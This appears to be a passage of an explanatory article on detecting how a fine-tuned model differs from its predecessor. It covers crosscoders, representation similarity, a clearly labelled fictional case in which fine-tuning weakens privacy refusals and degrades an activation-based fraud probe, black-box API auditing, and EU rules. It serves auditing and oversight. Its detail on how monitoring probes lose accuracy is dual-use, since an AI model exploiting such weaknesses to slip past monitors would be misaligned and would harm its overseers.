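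Minder and colleagues added chat features from a BatchTopK crosscoder to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own output. On the first few tokens of a response, the half of these features ranked most specific to chat reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the other half by only 6 per cent. The crosscoder's full set of features reduced it by 78 per cent on those tokens and by 59 per cent over whole responses. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than its features did, so a list of features does not fully describe what changed.

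A successful intervention shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that it is the whole mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model, which tests whether the direction already had the same effect before fine-tuning.

### An invented case

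This case and its numbers are fictional. A company fine-tunes its customer email assistant on manuals for new products. Before replacing the old version, A, with the new one, B, the company wants to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than two points, whether B still refuses to reveal other customers' details, and whether a fraud probe that reads layer 16 still works on B.

Versions A and B of a model answer the same 2,000 test emails. B gets 77 wrong that A got right and 83 right that A got wrong, so its accuracy is 0.3 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.5. This rules out a two-point loss in accuracy, even though 8 per cent of answers changed between right and wrong. But of 600 requests for other customers' details, A refuses 588 and B refuses only 540.

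To measure the noise floor, the company runs A on different servers, which changes 1.5 per cent of its answers. It also fine-tunes two more copies with other seeds. Their answers differ from B's on 3 per cent of the emails, and they refuse 537 and 544 of the 600 requests. Fine-tuning on the manuals therefore weakened refusals, and the drop can't be put down to an unlucky seed.

The layer comparison shows little change up to layer 11. At layer 16, debiased CKA between A and B is 0.45, compared with 0.97 between B and the other fine-tuned copies. Neighbourhood overlap is still 0.85, and fitting a rotation barely raises the average cosine above 0.87. When the company ranks the emails by how far they moved, it finds that the 200 that mention the new products moved far in the same direction. Removing them raises CKA to 0.96.

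Subtracting this shift from B's activations changes only 3 of the 200 answers, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changes 60. The shift has little effect on B's later layers, so the low CKA is mostly unrelated to behaviour. But the shift does affect the fraud probe, whose false-alarm rate on honest emails rises from 5 to 14 per cent, almost entirely because of those 200 emails.

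To explain the refusals, the company trains a BatchTopK crosscoder. One feature appears exclusive to B, has a ratio of 0.1 in the test for artefacts, and is active on requests for information. Removing this feature raises B's refusals from 540 to 583, while removing a random direction of the same size raises them only to 541. The company concludes that accuracy is equivalent within two points but that B's function has changed. It decides to repair the refusals and retrain the probe before releasing B.

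### From results to a verdict

In the table, "stable" means within the noise floor. Each verdict applies only to inputs like those tested.

| Outputs | Representations | Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable, including on shifted inputs | stable on all measures | no detectable change | keep the tests for the next version |
| stable | low cosine, high CKA | rotated coordinates | realign or retrain attached tools |
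| stable | low CKA, but linear maps fit well in both directions | stretched or mixed coordinates | refit tools with a linear map |
| stable | low CKA, and only the new activations predict the old | old information kept, activity added | remove the added activity and see whether outputs change |
| stable | linear maps fit badly in both directions | probably a different internal solution | test more unusual inputs and further training |
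| accuracy within the margin, flips above the noise floor | any | same accuracy, different answers | recheck decisions that relied on the old answers |
| accuracy interval extends beyond the margin on both sides | any | undecided | test more items |
| stable on the main test, different on shifted inputs | any | different function | repeat the safety evaluations |
| clearly different | high CKA | small internal change with a large effect, or a change in later layers | look for single directions and test them by intervention |

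### With API access only

An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies can still show that a model's behaviour has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether replies to the same prompts at two times come from the same distribution. The outsider has to save the old version's replies in advance, because the provider may retire that version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares the service with a reference copy that the outsider can run, which is possible only for models with published weights.

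Continuous monitoring can be expensive if it takes many queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost by searching for prompts on which the model's most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so that a slight change in the model visibly alters the replies. It reports that this costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that reads only output text. Such prompts help detect a change but exaggerate its size, so they can't show how much ordinary users would notice.

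An outsider who sees a difference in replies can't tell the cause from the replies alone. The provider may have fine-tuned or compressed the model, or may have left it unchanged but altered a hidden system prompt or sent some requests to another model. If the test finds no difference, the outsider can set an upper limit on how much behaviour changed on similar prompts, but can't conclude that the model computes the same function.

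Users also can't tell from output text how far a model's hidden activations moved, because some transformations change the activations without changing the model's outputs. If an API returns full output probabilities, users can learn something about the final layer, up to a linear map. An embedding service returns the embedding coordinates, so users can apply the similarity measures directly to that output.

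### Official criteria

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The term covers changes after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. The Act gives a new software architecture as an example, but only where it may affect compliance. The definition doesn't mention activations or any measure of internal similarity.

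This definition doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose measuring changes in behaviour, either through a model's profile of capabilities or through its answers to individual questions. Where this is too expensive, they suggest using proxies such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning, once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. They set no threshold, and the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Under their approach, a model with large internal drift but unchanged behaviour would still be the same model.

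The Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025 uses a simpler test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, explains that the guidance sets out when a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The guidance's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Because this threshold doesn't measure behaviour or representations, a long retraining could exceed it even if the model's answers barely changed, and a short fine-tuning run that weakens refusals would fall far below it.
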